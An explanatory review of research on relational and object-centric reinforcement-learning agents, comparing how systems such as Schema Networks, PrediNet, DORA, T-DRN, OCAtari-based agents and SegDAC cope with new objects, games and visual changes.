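In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) raised the paddle in Breakout by a few pixels and made several other layout changes. These changes only affect how objects are arranged, but the study is a useful starting point because one of the comparison agents also received information about objects.

A Schema Network learns how the game works instead of learning a policy. It describes each frame as a list of entities with attributes that are either on or off, and it learns small rules of cause and effect called schemas. One schema might predict a reward whenever the ball is next to a brick. A schema applies when all its conditions hold, and an attribute switches on at the next step if at least one schema predicts it:

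$$y=\bigvee_k\ \bigwedge_{c\in S_k}x_c$$

Here $x_c$ is 1 if condition $c$ holds for an entity or one of its neighbours, $S_k$ is the set of conditions in schema $k$, $y$ is the predicted attribute, $\bigwedge$ means "and", and $\bigvee$ means "or". Conditions refer to neighbours by their position relative to the entity, so a rule learned in one corner of the screen applies everywhere on it. The learning algorithm adds one schema at a time and accepts only schemas that make no false predictions on the training data. The system chooses its actions by picking a reward that seems reachable and searching backwards from it for moves that lead there.

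Kansky and colleagues compared Schema Networks with A3C, which adjusts its policy directly while playing several copies of the game at once. One version of A3C received only the image, while the other also received 34 image channels marking the type of object at each pixel and the parts of the paddle. They trained Schema Networks on a smaller version of Breakout for 100,000 frames and A3C on the standard version for 200,000. The table shows average scores with no further training.

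| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 36.3 |
| Paddle raised | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The A3C scores average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network scores average all five, so the selection favours A3C. Even so, object information helped A3C in only two of the four variations and never brought its scores close to the Schema Network's. A3C's score on standard Breakout is missing, so we can't tell how much of its performance it kept, and some of its low scores may come from an agent that was weak to begin with. Relations are also not the only difference between the systems, since a Schema Network plans ahead and A3C doesn't.

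In another experiment, bricks in six colours earned a point and bricks in two colours lost one. The colours were mixed at random in training, but in the test all the bricks that lost points were on one side. The Schema Network scored 5.8, A3C with entities 1.6 and A3C with images alone −3.8, although scores varied widely between episodes. All eight colours had occurred in training, so the test shows that the Schema Network had linked rewards to colours, but does not show how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

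In all of these experiments, the Schema Network received every pixel of every object as a separate entity with a label, such as "ball" or a particular part of the paddle, so it never had to recognise a ball itself. Repainting the ball would not change its label unless the program that supplied the label made a mistake.

### New shapes and colours

PrediNet starts from pixels. Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, designed it to turn an image into statements about pairs of objects. Like the agent that Zambaldi and colleagues built, it works on a convolutional grid tagged with coordinates. Each of its 32 heads uses attention to pick out two objects, $E_1$ and $E_2$, as weighted mixtures of the grid's vectors. The head compares them by subtraction:

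$$D=E_1W_S-E_2W_S$$

Each of the 16 columns of the learned matrix $W_S$ defines one relation, so $D$ contains 16 differences. All heads share this matrix, so they compute the same relations for different pairs of objects. Each head outputs its 16 differences and the coordinates of both objects, and the module outputs 640 numbers in total. Subtraction cancels any change that shifts both objects' features equally, but a new look can still affect which objects a head selects, because the attention depends on the features of the entire image.

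Shanahan and colleagues tested PrediNet on the Relations Game, a set of image-classification tasks with objects on a 3 × 3 grid. In the "between" task, for example, the network judges whether three objects form a line with identical objects at both ends. The training objects were shapes made of five squares. One test set had shapes made of six squares and the other had striped squares, and neither contained a shape or colour from training. The false examples included pairs that matched in colour but not shape, and pairs that matched in shape but not colour, so a network could not succeed by checking colour alone.

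The four comparison networks had the same convolutional layer and output layers as PrediNet, but a different module between them. Two used fully connected layers, one used a relation network and one used self-attention. PrediNet was the only network to score above 90 per cent on all five tasks with both sets of new objects. In a harder version of a matching task, it beat the others by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to say whether two objects matched in colour, shape, both or neither, it led every network except the self-attention one by at least 25 points.

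Shanahan and colleagues also tested whether the networks could reuse the relations they had learned. They trained each network on one task, froze everything except the output layers, and retrained those layers on another task. After training on the "between" task, PrediNet was the only network to reach 90 per cent at recognising patterns such as AAB in a column of striped squares. After training on patterns in columns, it learned patterns in rows with 85 per cent accuracy, while the other networks stayed at chance. When the first task already used rows, PrediNet beat only two of the four alternatives at deciding whether two rows had the same pattern.

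This is good evidence that a relational module can handle new shapes and colours without being given the objects. But the tasks are supervised, so the network receives the right answer for each training image and never has to act or work out which relation earns a reward. Shanahan and colleagues also chose simple images to avoid complications such as shadows and objects that hide one another. They tested a PrediNet in a reinforcement-learning agent on 57 Atari games, where it performed about as well as the original agent while using 69 per cent fewer parameters, but they did not change the games' appearance.

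### Telling the agent how a new object relates to others

Some facts about a new object are not visible. For example, a picture of an unfamiliar key doesn't show which door it opens. Vijay, Ganesh and colleagues (*Generalization to Novel Objects Using Prior Relational Knowledge*, 2019) therefore gave their agent a knowledge graph, in which each node is a kind of object and each edge is a relation of a certain type.

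In a variant of Sokoban, the agent has to push balls into the right buckets, and it receives a graph of how the objects are related. All edges from a ball to its bucket share one type, and all edges from the agent to things it can push share another. These types are arbitrary codes, so the agent has to learn from rewards how to act on each one. As in the graph network of Jiang and colleagues, the network updates each node's feature vector from its neighbours, with one matrix for each type of edge. It therefore applies the same matrices to two balls with the same types of edges, even if one of the balls never appeared in training. The agent then copies each node's vector to every square that object occupies, and later layers pass information from the squares back to the graph.

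In the easiest test, the agent trained with one kind of ball and had to push a new kind into the same bucket. In the hardest, it trained with five buckets and three kinds of ball for each, then was tested with only new balls and buckets. The agent with the graph solved over 80 per cent of test levels within 100 steps, while an ordinary DQN failed completely.

The DQN's failure is weak evidence, because it received no information about what the new symbols meant. When there are several new balls and buckets, nothing on the screen shows which belong together. A more informative comparison used an agent with the same graph, but with all edges given the same type. That agent learned the training levels but failed with new objects, so the types of relation mattered, not only having a graph. When Vijay and colleagues deleted the edge between the ball and the bucket from a trained agent's graph,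 the agent still pushed the ball, but no longer towards the bucket.

Someone has to write the graph, and the agent needs a correct symbol for every object on the screen. Vijay and colleagues took these symbols from the game program, so the agent never receives an object's colour or shape. A new object is therefore just a new symbol with known connections in the graph.

### How DORA learns a relation such as "above"

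DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy) learns relations that were not hand-coded. In *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (2022), Doumas, Puebla and colleagues present it as a theory of how people apply what they know in one domain to another. They argue that this requires both detecting that a relation such as "above" is present and representing which object is above which, in a form that works for any two objects.

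DORA starts with a visual preprocessor that detects edges and treats every closed outline as one object. For each object it reports size, position and colour. DORA represents a quantity such as height by the amount of activity in a group of units, so a higher object produces more activity. For two objects $a$ and $b$, the difference is

$$E_{a,b}=\sum_i(a_i-b_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activities of unit $i$ for each object. The result is positive if $a$ is higher, negative if $b$ is higher and zero if they are level, wherever they are on the screen. DORA gets this sign from timing. The object with the larger value receives more input and fires first, and a small circuit then attaches a feature meaning "more" to it and one meaning "less" to the other. Objects with equal values fire together and get a feature meaning "same".

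At this point, the ball's description contains "more" and "height", but also its exact position, size and colour. DORA separates the relation from these details by comparing examples. Suppose the ball is above the paddle on one screen and the paddle is above the ball on another. DORA can match the ball from the first screen with the paddle from the second, since both are higher than something. The features they share receive input from both and become about twice as active as the rest. DORA then adds a new unit and connects it to each feature in proportion to that feature's activity. After many comparisons, the unit responds strongly to "more" and "height" and only weakly to any particular colour or position, so it represents "higher than something".

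Another unit comes to represent "lower than something" in the same way. The two roles usually occur together, so when DORA compares two scenes that contain both, it adds a unit that links them into a single relation, above(ball, paddle). To mark which object has which role, DORA activates the unit for "higher" immediately before the unit for the ball, and the unit for "lower" immediately before the unit for the paddle. Swapping the objects gives above(paddle, ball) with the same units. "Above" therefore has the same representation for any pair of objects, including unfamiliar ones.

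In a first test, Doumas and colleagues gave DORA 150 images of assorted shapes and no feedback. Within about 1,000 comparisons, it had learned all 15 relations, such as wider, taller and left of, that were available from the five measurements in the data. When they used 50 measurements and added many irrelevant features, DORA needed about 10,000.

### From Breakout to Pong

To learn relations from Breakout, DORA played 250 games with random moves and compared objects from the resulting screens. It then played 1,000 games to learn which moves to make, using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. After each move it adjusts one entry:

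$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ controls the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A state consists of two relations: whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, to the right or level with it, and whether the ball has moved left, right or neither since the previous step. With nine states and three actions, the table has only 27 entries.

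The table is this small because Doumas and colleagues chose which relations to include. DORA had learned many others from the same screens, such as "wider" and "larger", and the researchers acknowledge that a full account would have to explain how a learner picks the relevant ones from a large set. An agent that learns from pixels has to work out which relations matter as well as how to play the game.

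In Pong the paddle is at the side of the screen and moves up and down, so the rules learned in Breakout don't apply directly. DORA represents a move as a relation between the paddle after the move and the paddle before it. Moving right in Breakout is right-of(paddle after, paddle before), and moving up in Pong is above(paddle after, paddle before). Both relations contain the feature "more", so DORA can match them. It then copies the rest of each Breakout rule into Pong and replaces the horizontal relations with vertical ones.

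| Rule learned in Breakout | Rule inferred for Pong |
|---|---|
| Ball right of paddle: move right | Ball above paddle: move up |
| Ball left of paddle: move left | Ball below paddle: move down |
| Ball level with paddle horizontally: stay | Ball level with paddle vertically: stay |

The rules would work equally well if DORA matched "right" with "down" for both the ball's position and the paddle's move, because the paddle would still go towards the ball.

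Doumas and colleagues compared DORA with four networks. Three of them received objects from DORA's own preprocessor.

| Network | Input | Breakout games in training |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Pixels | 31,003 |
| DQN | Preprocessor | 20,739 |
| Deep network trained on correct moves | Preprocessor | 4,002 |
| Graph network | Preprocessor | 10,000 |

The four other networks all learned to play Breakout well but scored zero in Pong. DORA played Pong well from its first game and over the next 99. After learning Pong, the other networks played Breakout very poorly, whereas DORA's Breakout score did not change significantly.

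The preprocessor cannot explain the gap, because three of the networks that failed also had it. A relational inductive bias in the broad sense cannot explain it either, because a graph network has one and still failed. DORA's advantage comes from representing its rules in a form it can copy and edit, and from having a procedure for copying and editing them.

The comparison is also uneven because only DORA had a step for learning Pong's controls. During its first game, DORA tried out the available moves and recorded how each one changed the paddle's position, which it needed to know to match "up" with "right". In the other networks, the output for "move right" in Breakout had no built-in connection to moving up, so they were almost certain to score zero. The experiment shows that DORA can transfer between these games, but not how well a deep network would do if it could also learn what the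 controls did.

Doumas and colleagues found some further support for the explanation by weakening the inhibition that keeps DORA's units firing in sequence, which disrupts the links between roles and objects. When they did this from the start, DORA still played Breakout poorly after 20,000 games. When they did it after DORA had learned to play Breakout well, DORA failed to transfer to Pong. Transfer in DORA therefore depends on these links, although another system might transfer in a different way.

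Another variation came closer to testing a change of appearance. DORA learned its relations from 300 rendered pictures of three-dimensional shapes and never added to them from game screens. With these relations it learned Breakout in 800 games and again transferred to Pong, so "left of" carried over from pictures of solid shapes to a flat game screen. DORA's design makes this result expected, as long as the preprocessor still finds the objects. The preprocessor looks for closed outlines, which suits both kinds of image, but a patterned background full of outlines would be a much harder test.

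The evidence from people is limited. An earlier version of the work, *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer* by Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2019), compared DORA with two newcomers to the games, who each played 300 games of Breakout and then moved to Pong. In the 2022 paper, Doumas and colleagues report that people transferred in both directions in what they call a small study, where people played one game for 50 minutes and the other for 10. This ability is unsurprising, but results from two players cannot show how much people gain from transfer or whether they do it by DORA's method.

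### Unfamiliar targets in a home

Qi and Zhang (2026), in *Difference-Based Relational Learning for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Visual Navigation*, apply relations to robot navigation. The robot must find a named object, such as a roll of toilet paper, of a kind that was never its target in training. Their network, T-DRN, compares the target with every object the robot's camera detects.

Each detected object enters as a list of 303 numbers. Three give the position and area of the box around it, and the other 300 are a word vector for its label, from a system called GloVe in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. The target has a list of the same form. T-DRN passes both through the same learned layer to get encodings $x_i$ and $x_T$, then takes the size of the difference in each component:

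$$d_i=\lvert Wx_i-Wx_T\rvert$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix. After further processing, T-DRN averages the differences over all the objects in view. It keeps the averages from the current and previous frames so that it doesn't immediately lose a target that leaves a narrow camera view. A recurrent network then chooses a move.

Qi and Zhang used 22 kinds of target, holding back either four or eight for the test and training the agent on the rest in simulated rooms. The test rooms were also new. They then put the simulation-trained agent on a small wheeled robot in a real office, bedroom and living room. TDANet, the strongest competitor, uses attention to pick out the objects most relevant to the target, and MJOLNIR uses a fixed graph of how objects relate. The table shows the percentage of successful searches.

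| Test | MJOLNIR | TDANet | T-DRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new kinds, all searches | 20.7 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| Four new kinds, longer searches | 10.6 | 47.7 | 57.2 |
| Eight new kinds, all searches | 12.3 | 53.4 | 62.7 |
| Eight new kinds, longer searches | 6.0 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Real robot | 20.5 | 53.8 | 64.1 |

T-DRN found more targets than TDANet in simulation, but by less direct routes. On a measure that also rewards short paths, the two tied at 25.3 per cent with four new kinds of target, and T-DRN was slightly behind with eight, at 20.2 per cent against 20.4.

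In 39 robot trials each, T-DRN succeeded 25 times and TDANet 21, a gap that chance could easily produce. Qi and Zhang also tested T-DRN on the robot with components removed. It succeeded in 7.7 per cent of trials with neither the differences between objects and target nor the memory of the previous frame, 18.0 per cent with the memory alone, 51.3 per cent with the differences alone, and 64.1 per cent with both. Comparing objects with the target clearly contributed more than the memory did. But without the memory, T-DRN did no better than TDANet, so its lead on the robot can't be credited to its way of comparing objects.

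In another experiment, the agent used only the objects most similar to the target. Success fell from 62.7 per cent with all objects to 39.2 per cent with the seven most similar and 22.8 per cent with the two most similar. Horsch and colleagues had found that cutting most connections between parts of the image helped an agent generalise, but in a search task, objects that look irrelevant may help the robot work out where it is. Qi and Zhang attribute MJOLNIR's low score on the robot to its fixed graph, which covers only the 22 kinds of object from the simulation. Relations specified in advance don't help with an object that isn't in the graph, and the same would apply to the knowledge graph in the Sokoban experiments.

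Qi and Zhang's comparison does not use the appearance of objects, although they present the use of differences as a way to cope with the gap in appearance between simulated and real objects. On the robot, an object detector called YOLOv7 turns the camera image into boxes and labels, so the agent receives the word vector for "chair" whether the chair is real or simulated. Because the detector handles the unfamiliar appearance, the relational part only has to handle the unfamiliar target.

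### The objection that someone else supplied the objects

Most of these systems never have to deal with visual change, though they are often cited as evidence that relations help with it. Schema Networks and the Sokoban agent receive correct labels from the game. T-DRN gets its labels from a detector, and DORA's preprocessor has a built-in rule that a closed outline is an object. Doumas and colleagues report in the 2019 version that this preprocessor works as well on game screens as Mask R-CNN, a trained network for outlining objects. If such a system still works after a ball is repainted, its success may be due entirely to the component that finds the ball.

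Researchers who supply the objects usually reply that finding objects and reasoning about them are separate problems. Vijay and colleagues point to the many existing methods for extracting objects and say that they study how to use the resulting symbols. Kansky and colleagues likewise rely on a vision system to determine what counts as an entity. Studying reasoning separately is sensible if it remains difficult after the objects have been found.

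In the comparisons, giving a network good object inputs was not enough. A3C received object labels and still did poorly when the layout of Breakout changed, and three networks with DORA's preprocessor scored zero in Pong. Evidence also suggests that adding a relational module to a pixel network doesn't solve the problem of visual change. Doumas and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2018), who trained a relation network to judge whether two objects in an image were the same. The training images included squares and cyan objects, but no cyan squares. The network's accuracy fell to chance on test images of two identical cyan squares.

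The reply is a weaker defence of claims about appearance. Showing that an agent needs relations as well as objects doesn't show that relations make it robust to a new look, and only PrediNet's results bear directly on that claim. Supplying clean objects can also hide a weakness in the relational part itself. The algorithm that learns schemas requires data in which the same situation never leads to two different outcomes, and Kansky and colleagues removed contradictory cases before training. An extractor that sometimes missed the ball would create more contradictions, because identical descriptions would sometimes be followed by a bounce and sometimes by nothing. A Schema Network trained on its output might fail to learn the rules of Breakout even if no colours changed.

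## What the object extractor contributes

One way to measure how much the extractor contributes to an agent's visual robustness is to give extracted objects to an ordinary network with no relational module, change the game's appearance, and see how much of its score the agent keeps.

### How a repainted sprite reaches the policy

The simplest source of objects is the game's own memory. *OCAtari* (2023) presents a software package that extracts lists of objects from Atari games, and one of its two methods reads each object's position from this memory. According to a poster on *OCAtari*, the package covers more than 50 games, and its memory method outperforms SPACE and SPACE+MOC, two systems that learn to detect objects in screen images.

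HackAtari can turn a ball red without changing its coordinates because the game stores colours and positions in different memory cells. An agent that receives only positions and sizes gets the same input before and after the change, so its steady score is not evidence that it could find a red ball on a screen.

Other extractors start from the image. A detector can mark each object's region, and the policy then receives either the original pixels in that region or a plain shape in their place. A plain shape has no colour, so repainting an object affects the policy only if the detector misses or mislabels the object. A detector that searched for known colours would miss a repainted ball.

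Learned slots work differently. A slot is a vector that a network learns to assign to one object, without labels. Slot Attention, the best-known method, divides the image among a fixed number $K$ of slots over several rounds of attention. Training typically asks a decoder $D$ to rebuild the image $x$ from the slots $s_1,\dots,s_K$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-D(s_1,\dots,s_K)\rVert^2$$

The decoder can reconstruct a red ball only if some slot encodes that the ball is red. Training therefore makes the slots encode colour, so changing an object's colour changes the vector that the policy receives. A colour absent from training may also disrupt how the network divides the image.

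Large pretrained vision models are another option, because they can outline objects without training on the task. The outline of a cube may well stay the same after the cube is repainted. But if the policy also receives the model's features for that region, the new colour can change those features, by an amount that depends on the pretraining.

### Object lists under colour changes

A short paper by much of the team behind HackAtari clearly shows the effect of leaving colour out of the object list. In *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained PPO agents on either pixels or OCAtari's object lists, then tested both kinds on recoloured games. Each table cell gives the mean score in the original game, then in the changed one.

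| Change | Pixel agent | Agent with object list |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: red player, blue opponent | 91 → 3 | 86 → 90 |
| Breakout: red paddle | 153 → 8 | 34 → 45 |
| Breakout: red bricks | 153 → 228 | 34 → 38 |
| Freeway: black cars | 32 → 23 | 32 → 31 |

The list agent lost almost nothing when colours changed, as its input guarantees, and the small rises and falls lie within the spread between runs. However, its input protects it only from colour changes. When the two boxers switched positions, its score fell from 86 to 36, although results varied widely between runs.

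In Breakout, the list agent kept all of its score when the game was repainted, but it had scored only 34 in the original game, less than a quarter of the pixel agent's 153. Blüml and colleagues suggest that reducing the scene to a vector of numbers makes spatial relationships harder to infer. An agent can look robust in a repainted game without ever having learned to play well, which is a reason to report original scores next to retained performance.

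### Objects drawn back into a picture

The same group tried to keep the input an image while making it independent of colour, like the object list. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, turn detected objects into simple images aligned with the original screen, which a standard convolutional agent can use without changes to its architecture. The 2025 preprint of this study compares five object-based input formats with ordinary pixels.

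| Format | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Object masks | The original pixels inside each object's bounding box, black everywhere else |
| Binary masks | A plain block in place of each object, with the same brightness for all |
| Class masks | A plain block for each object, with a value that depends on its class |
| Planes | A separate black-and-white image for each class of object |
| Semantic vector | OCAtari's list of object properties, with no picture |

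Planes are what the published version calls object channels. For a class $c$, such as "enemy", the value at pixel $(u,v)$ is

$$C_c(u,v)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if an object of class } c \text{ covers } (u,v)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This definition does not include colour, so repainting an enemy leaves its channel unchanged. Changing the enemy's class moves its block to another channel. Neither change affects a binary mask, because it records only whether any object is present. Object masks keep the original pixels, so a new colour does change them.

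The preprint's agents all learned with PPO for 40 million frames on the original games, with three runs per format. The agent from each run then played ten episodes per variation without further training. The table shows interquartile mean scores for the appearance changes, again with the original score followed by the score after the change.

| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Vector |
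|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: red player, blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 97 → 97 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Breakout: red bricks | 290 → 306 | 324 → 315 | 360 → 347 | 271 → 279 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway: black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 32 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
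| River Raid: colour set 2 | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| River Raid: colour set 4 | 7,849 → 5,759 | 7,939 → 7,435 | 8,077 → 8,199 | 8,160 → 8,066 | 7,954 → 7,961 | 3,934 → 3,633 |
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
| Amidar: player becomes paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 | 449 → 439 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |

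Binary masks, class masks and planes removed nearly all the damage from recolouring. They also matched or beat the pixel agent in most of the original games shown here, unlike the vector, which scored about half as much as the pixel agent in River Raid and a sixth as much in Breakout. Binary masks and the vector both leave out how objects look, but the masks lay the objects out as a picture for a convolutional network, and that layout seems to account for much of their better play.

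These results set an upper limit on how much such inputs can help a real vision system, because the program drew the masks from object locations supplied by OCAtari. No detector had to find a red paddle.

### Background or sprite?

Object masks are less robust than the plain blocks, but they help identify the cause of a failure. They remove the background and keep each object's original appearance, so if the pixel agent fails and the object-mask agent does not, the failure probably involved the background.

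River Raid shows this pattern. With colour set 2, the pixel agent kept 5 per cent of its raw score, while the object-mask agent kept 97 per cent, even though the aircraft and ships in the masked input also had new colours. Most of the pixel agent's loss therefore seems to come from the river and its banks, which the masks remove. Colour set 3 gave almost the same result. With colour set 4, the pixel agent kept 73 per cent, so the loss also depends on which new colours the tester chooses.

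In Boxing, only the fighters changed colour, but blacking out the ring raised the score in the recoloured game from −2 to 77, possibly because a red boxer is hard to see against the ring in greyscale but stands out against black.

Freeway also fits this explanation, as a case where object masks did not help. The score with masks still fell from 33 to 22, about as much as the pixel agent's. The extractor located every car, but the masking step showed black cars on a black background, which presumably hid their positions from the agent.

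How well object masks protect an agent also varies between experiments. In the earlier short paper, an object-mask agent kept 8 per cent of its Breakout score when the paddle turned red (218 to 18), compared with 53 per cent in the preprint. Agents using binary masks kept nearly all of their score in both papers.

### When the enemies become pigs

The two Amidar variations each replace a sprite without changing the game's logic, but they had opposite effects on the two agents. When the enemy warriors became pigs, the planes agent fell from about 526 points to 108, while the pixel agent stayed at 555. When the player's figure became a paint roller, the planes agent was unaffected and the pixel agent fell from 565 to 150.

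The pixel agent presumably reacted similarly to warriors and pigs, but depended on the look of its own character. A likely explanation for the result with the planes is that the extractor put pigs in a separate class. The pigs would then appear in a channel that had always been blank, and the warriors' channel would be empty, so the agent would play as if no enemies were on the screen.

Results for the other formats are consistent with this explanation. Binary masks don't record class, and the score of the agent using them did not fall. Class masks would give the pigs a new value but still show them as blocks in the same image, and that agent's score did not fall either. The preprint does not test the explanation directly, but a simple test would be to copy the pigs into the warriors' channel and see whether the score recovers.

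The planes failure recurred when the evaluation randomly repeated a quarter of the agents' actions, with a drop from 527 to 108. A few deterministic episodes therefore don't explain it, though both results came from the same three trained agents.

A class label can therefore reintroduce a dependence on appearance into an input that contains no colours. The extractor's classification of objects is unusually important when each class has its own channel, because the network has separate weights for each channel. Binary masks avoid the problem, but they hide the colour that marks an edible ghost in Ms. Pac-Man.

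### What the published version concludes

The preprint presents masking as a general idea and recommends no single format. It reports that planes generally perform best but need more computation, and that the right choice depends on the game. The published version concentrates on object channels, which Blüml and colleagues conclude substantially improve zero-shot robustness while staying competitive in the original games.

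The preprint replaced the screen with masks. The published version also combines object channels with raw pixels, and finds better robustness and faster learning than with pixels alone. Adding the pixels removes the guarantee that a new colour cannot reach the network, but it lets the agent use scenery that the extractor leaves out, such as the walls of a maze. The preprint's Amidar result suggests that "improve robustness" holds on average, with exceptions for individual games and sprites.

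*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already added such channels to DQN, two of its variants and A3C in five Atari games, including Freeway and River Raid.

Some researchers use channels to remove vision from an experiment. *Reason to Play* (2026) compares people and AI models as they learn simple video games in which colour alone identifies each type of object. A network that receives the coloured image has to learn to separate the colours while it learns the rules. To isolate rule learning, the researchers gave their DQN-style agent one binary channel per sprite type. Repainting a sprite in another sprite's colour would mislead a human player but would not change the channels.

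### Slots that a network learns for itself

Agents with learned slots have no access to the game's memory, so they are a fairer test of whether object extraction still works when the environment looks different. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues evaluate such extractors directly in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, measuring how well they divide images into objects and how well another network can predict each object's properties from their output. These measures do not determine an agent's score, because a policy may not need a perfect division, or may fail to use one.

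Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the agents themselves. A red ball moves among coloured shapes on a plain background, and the agent has four tasks:

- Object Goal: reach the blue square without touching anything else.
- Object Interaction: push the blue square into a goal area.
- Object Comparison: reach the only object that has no duplicate in the scene.
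- Property Comparison: reach the object whose colour or shape is unique.

Several slot extractors were trained on images of random scenes, and PPO agents were then trained on top of them for 2 million steps, with three runs each. For comparison, some agents received the whole image as one vector, some received a grid of image regions, and one received the true state of every object from the simulator. Agents with slots or regions used a transformer to combine them.

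On Object Goal, every type of input except a pretrained single vector led to success rates above 80 per cent. On Object Interaction, SLATE was the only slot extractor that did well, at about 80 per cent, and an ordinary convolutional agent did equally well. On the two comparison tasks, agents with any pretrained slot extractor except IODINE performed nearly as well as the agent with true object states, while agents with image regions failed.

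The region agents also had a transformer to relate their inputs, so attention between parts of the picture was not enough. Attention over grid cells succeeded in Box-World, but keys and boxes there are only one or two pixels wide, so cells and objects nearly coincide. The shapes in Yoon and colleagues' scenes are larger, and one region may contain part of an object or parts of several.

### New colours and a perfect object list

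Yoon and colleagues then introduced colours that the agents had not seen in training. In Object Goal and Object Interaction, they recoloured only the distractors, and performance stayed fairly stable. The blue square looked the same, so an agent that could find it needed to know little about the other shapes.

The comparison tasks were much harder, because every object matters when the agent has to find the odd one out. Success fell significantly for every agent that had performed above chance. The sharpest drop was for the agent with true object states, whose success rate fell from almost 100 per cent to between 2 and 30 per cent. Slot agents also did worse but held up better, except in Property Comparison with one unseen colour.

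An agent with a perfect extractor can still be very vulnerable to a new colour. The simulator's state identified each type of object by an index number, so an unseen type had a number that the network had never processed. OCAtari's list protected agents in Boxing and Breakout because it omitted appearance. The comparison tasks required the list to include appearance because colour and shape determine which object is the target.

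The transformer did not generalise well either, even though the task depends on relations between objects. An agent only needs to know whether two objects match, whether or not their colours are familiar. A relational bottleneck would pass on only whether they match, whereas an ordinary transformer also passes on the unfamiliar index number. Yoon and colleagues did not test a bottleneck, which would be a natural candidate here.

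They also tried SLATE in a simulated three-dimensional scene, where a robot finger has to touch a blue object before any other. SLATE sometimes split several objects between slots and did not capture the finger accurately. The agent using SLATE still learned faster and succeeded more often than the alternatives, including the agent given the true object states. An extractor's errors in outlining objects therefore don't reliably predict how well an agent will perform.

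### SegDAC: outlines from pretrained models

More recently, *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2026) introduced an agent for robot-arm tasks whose object extractor comes from models trained on large collections of images.

1. The agent receives one camera image and a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background".
2. YOLO-World, a detector that accepts words as search terms, draws a box around each match.
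3. EfficientViT-SAM, a segmentation model, outlines the object inside each box. A quick clean-up step removes specks and fills gaps in the outlines.
4. The segmentation model has already computed a feature vector for each small patch of the image. SegDAC averages the vectors of the patches that overlap an outline by at least four pixels, which gives one vector, or token, per object.
5. A transformer combines the tokens with information about the robot's own joints and chooses an action.

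Both vision models stay frozen, and only the last step learns from reward. The number of tokens changes between frames as objects come into view or the detector loses them. A wrong label from the detector doesn't affect the outline, because the segmentation model uses only the box.

Repainting the cube could stop the detector from finding it or change the cube's token. The patch features reflect the cube's appearance, but they also contain information from the rest of the image, because the vision model mixes information between patches before SegDAC selects any. A new table texture could therefore change the cube's token even if the cube's outline was perfect. Unlike OCAtari's list, the tokens are not guaranteed to stay the same when colours change, so any robustness comes from what the vision models and the policy have learned.

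Brown and Berseth tested SegDAC on eight tasks from the ManiSkill3 simulator, with 12 types of visual change at three levels of difficulty. SegDAC improved on earlier methods for visual generalisation by 15 per cent on the easy changes, 66 per cent on the medium ones and 88 per cent on the hardest. It learned as quickly as DrQ-v2, a pixel-based agent known for fast learning, without using image augmentation during reinforcement learning.

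The percentages are relative improvements, and the largest one is where the other methods do worst. For example, a rise from 20 to 37.6 points would be an 88 per cent improvement but would still leave most of the task unsolved.

Brown and Berseth also removed or altered parts of the system. Removing the encoding of each object's position made training unstable on the harder tasks. Forcing every frame to have the same number of segments lowered performance, most of all in tasks where the number normally varies a lot. Neither replacing all the search words with synonyms nor using one shared list of words for every task made a measurable difference. Including "background" among the search words improved generalisation, which they attribute to the policy having to learn to ignore irrelevant regions.

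These changes show which details of the design matter, but they do not isolate the benefit of dividing the scene into objects, because SegDAC differs from an ordinary pixel agent in its pretrained features and its transformer as well as its object tokens. PIE-G, which appeared in the comparison with T2RD, also uses a frozen pretrained encoder but compresses the image into a single vector. Comparing SegDAC with an agent that compressed the output of SegDAC's own encoder into a single vector would show how much the object tokens add.

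### Gains without a relational module

Agents given binary masks, class masks or planes showed the clearest gains from extraction alone. They used a standard convolutional network with no module for comparing objects, and they kept almost all of their score when sprites changed colour. For these Atari games, then, accurate object locations are enough to handle colour changes, so a relational agent that does equally well with the same locations is not evidence that relational processing helps. The masks gave no comparable protection when the rules changed.

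*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) similarly proposes hiding unimportant image regions from large pretrained robot policies. The design builds on evidence from computer vision that masking the background improves performance on unfamiliar images. It does not use relations between objects.

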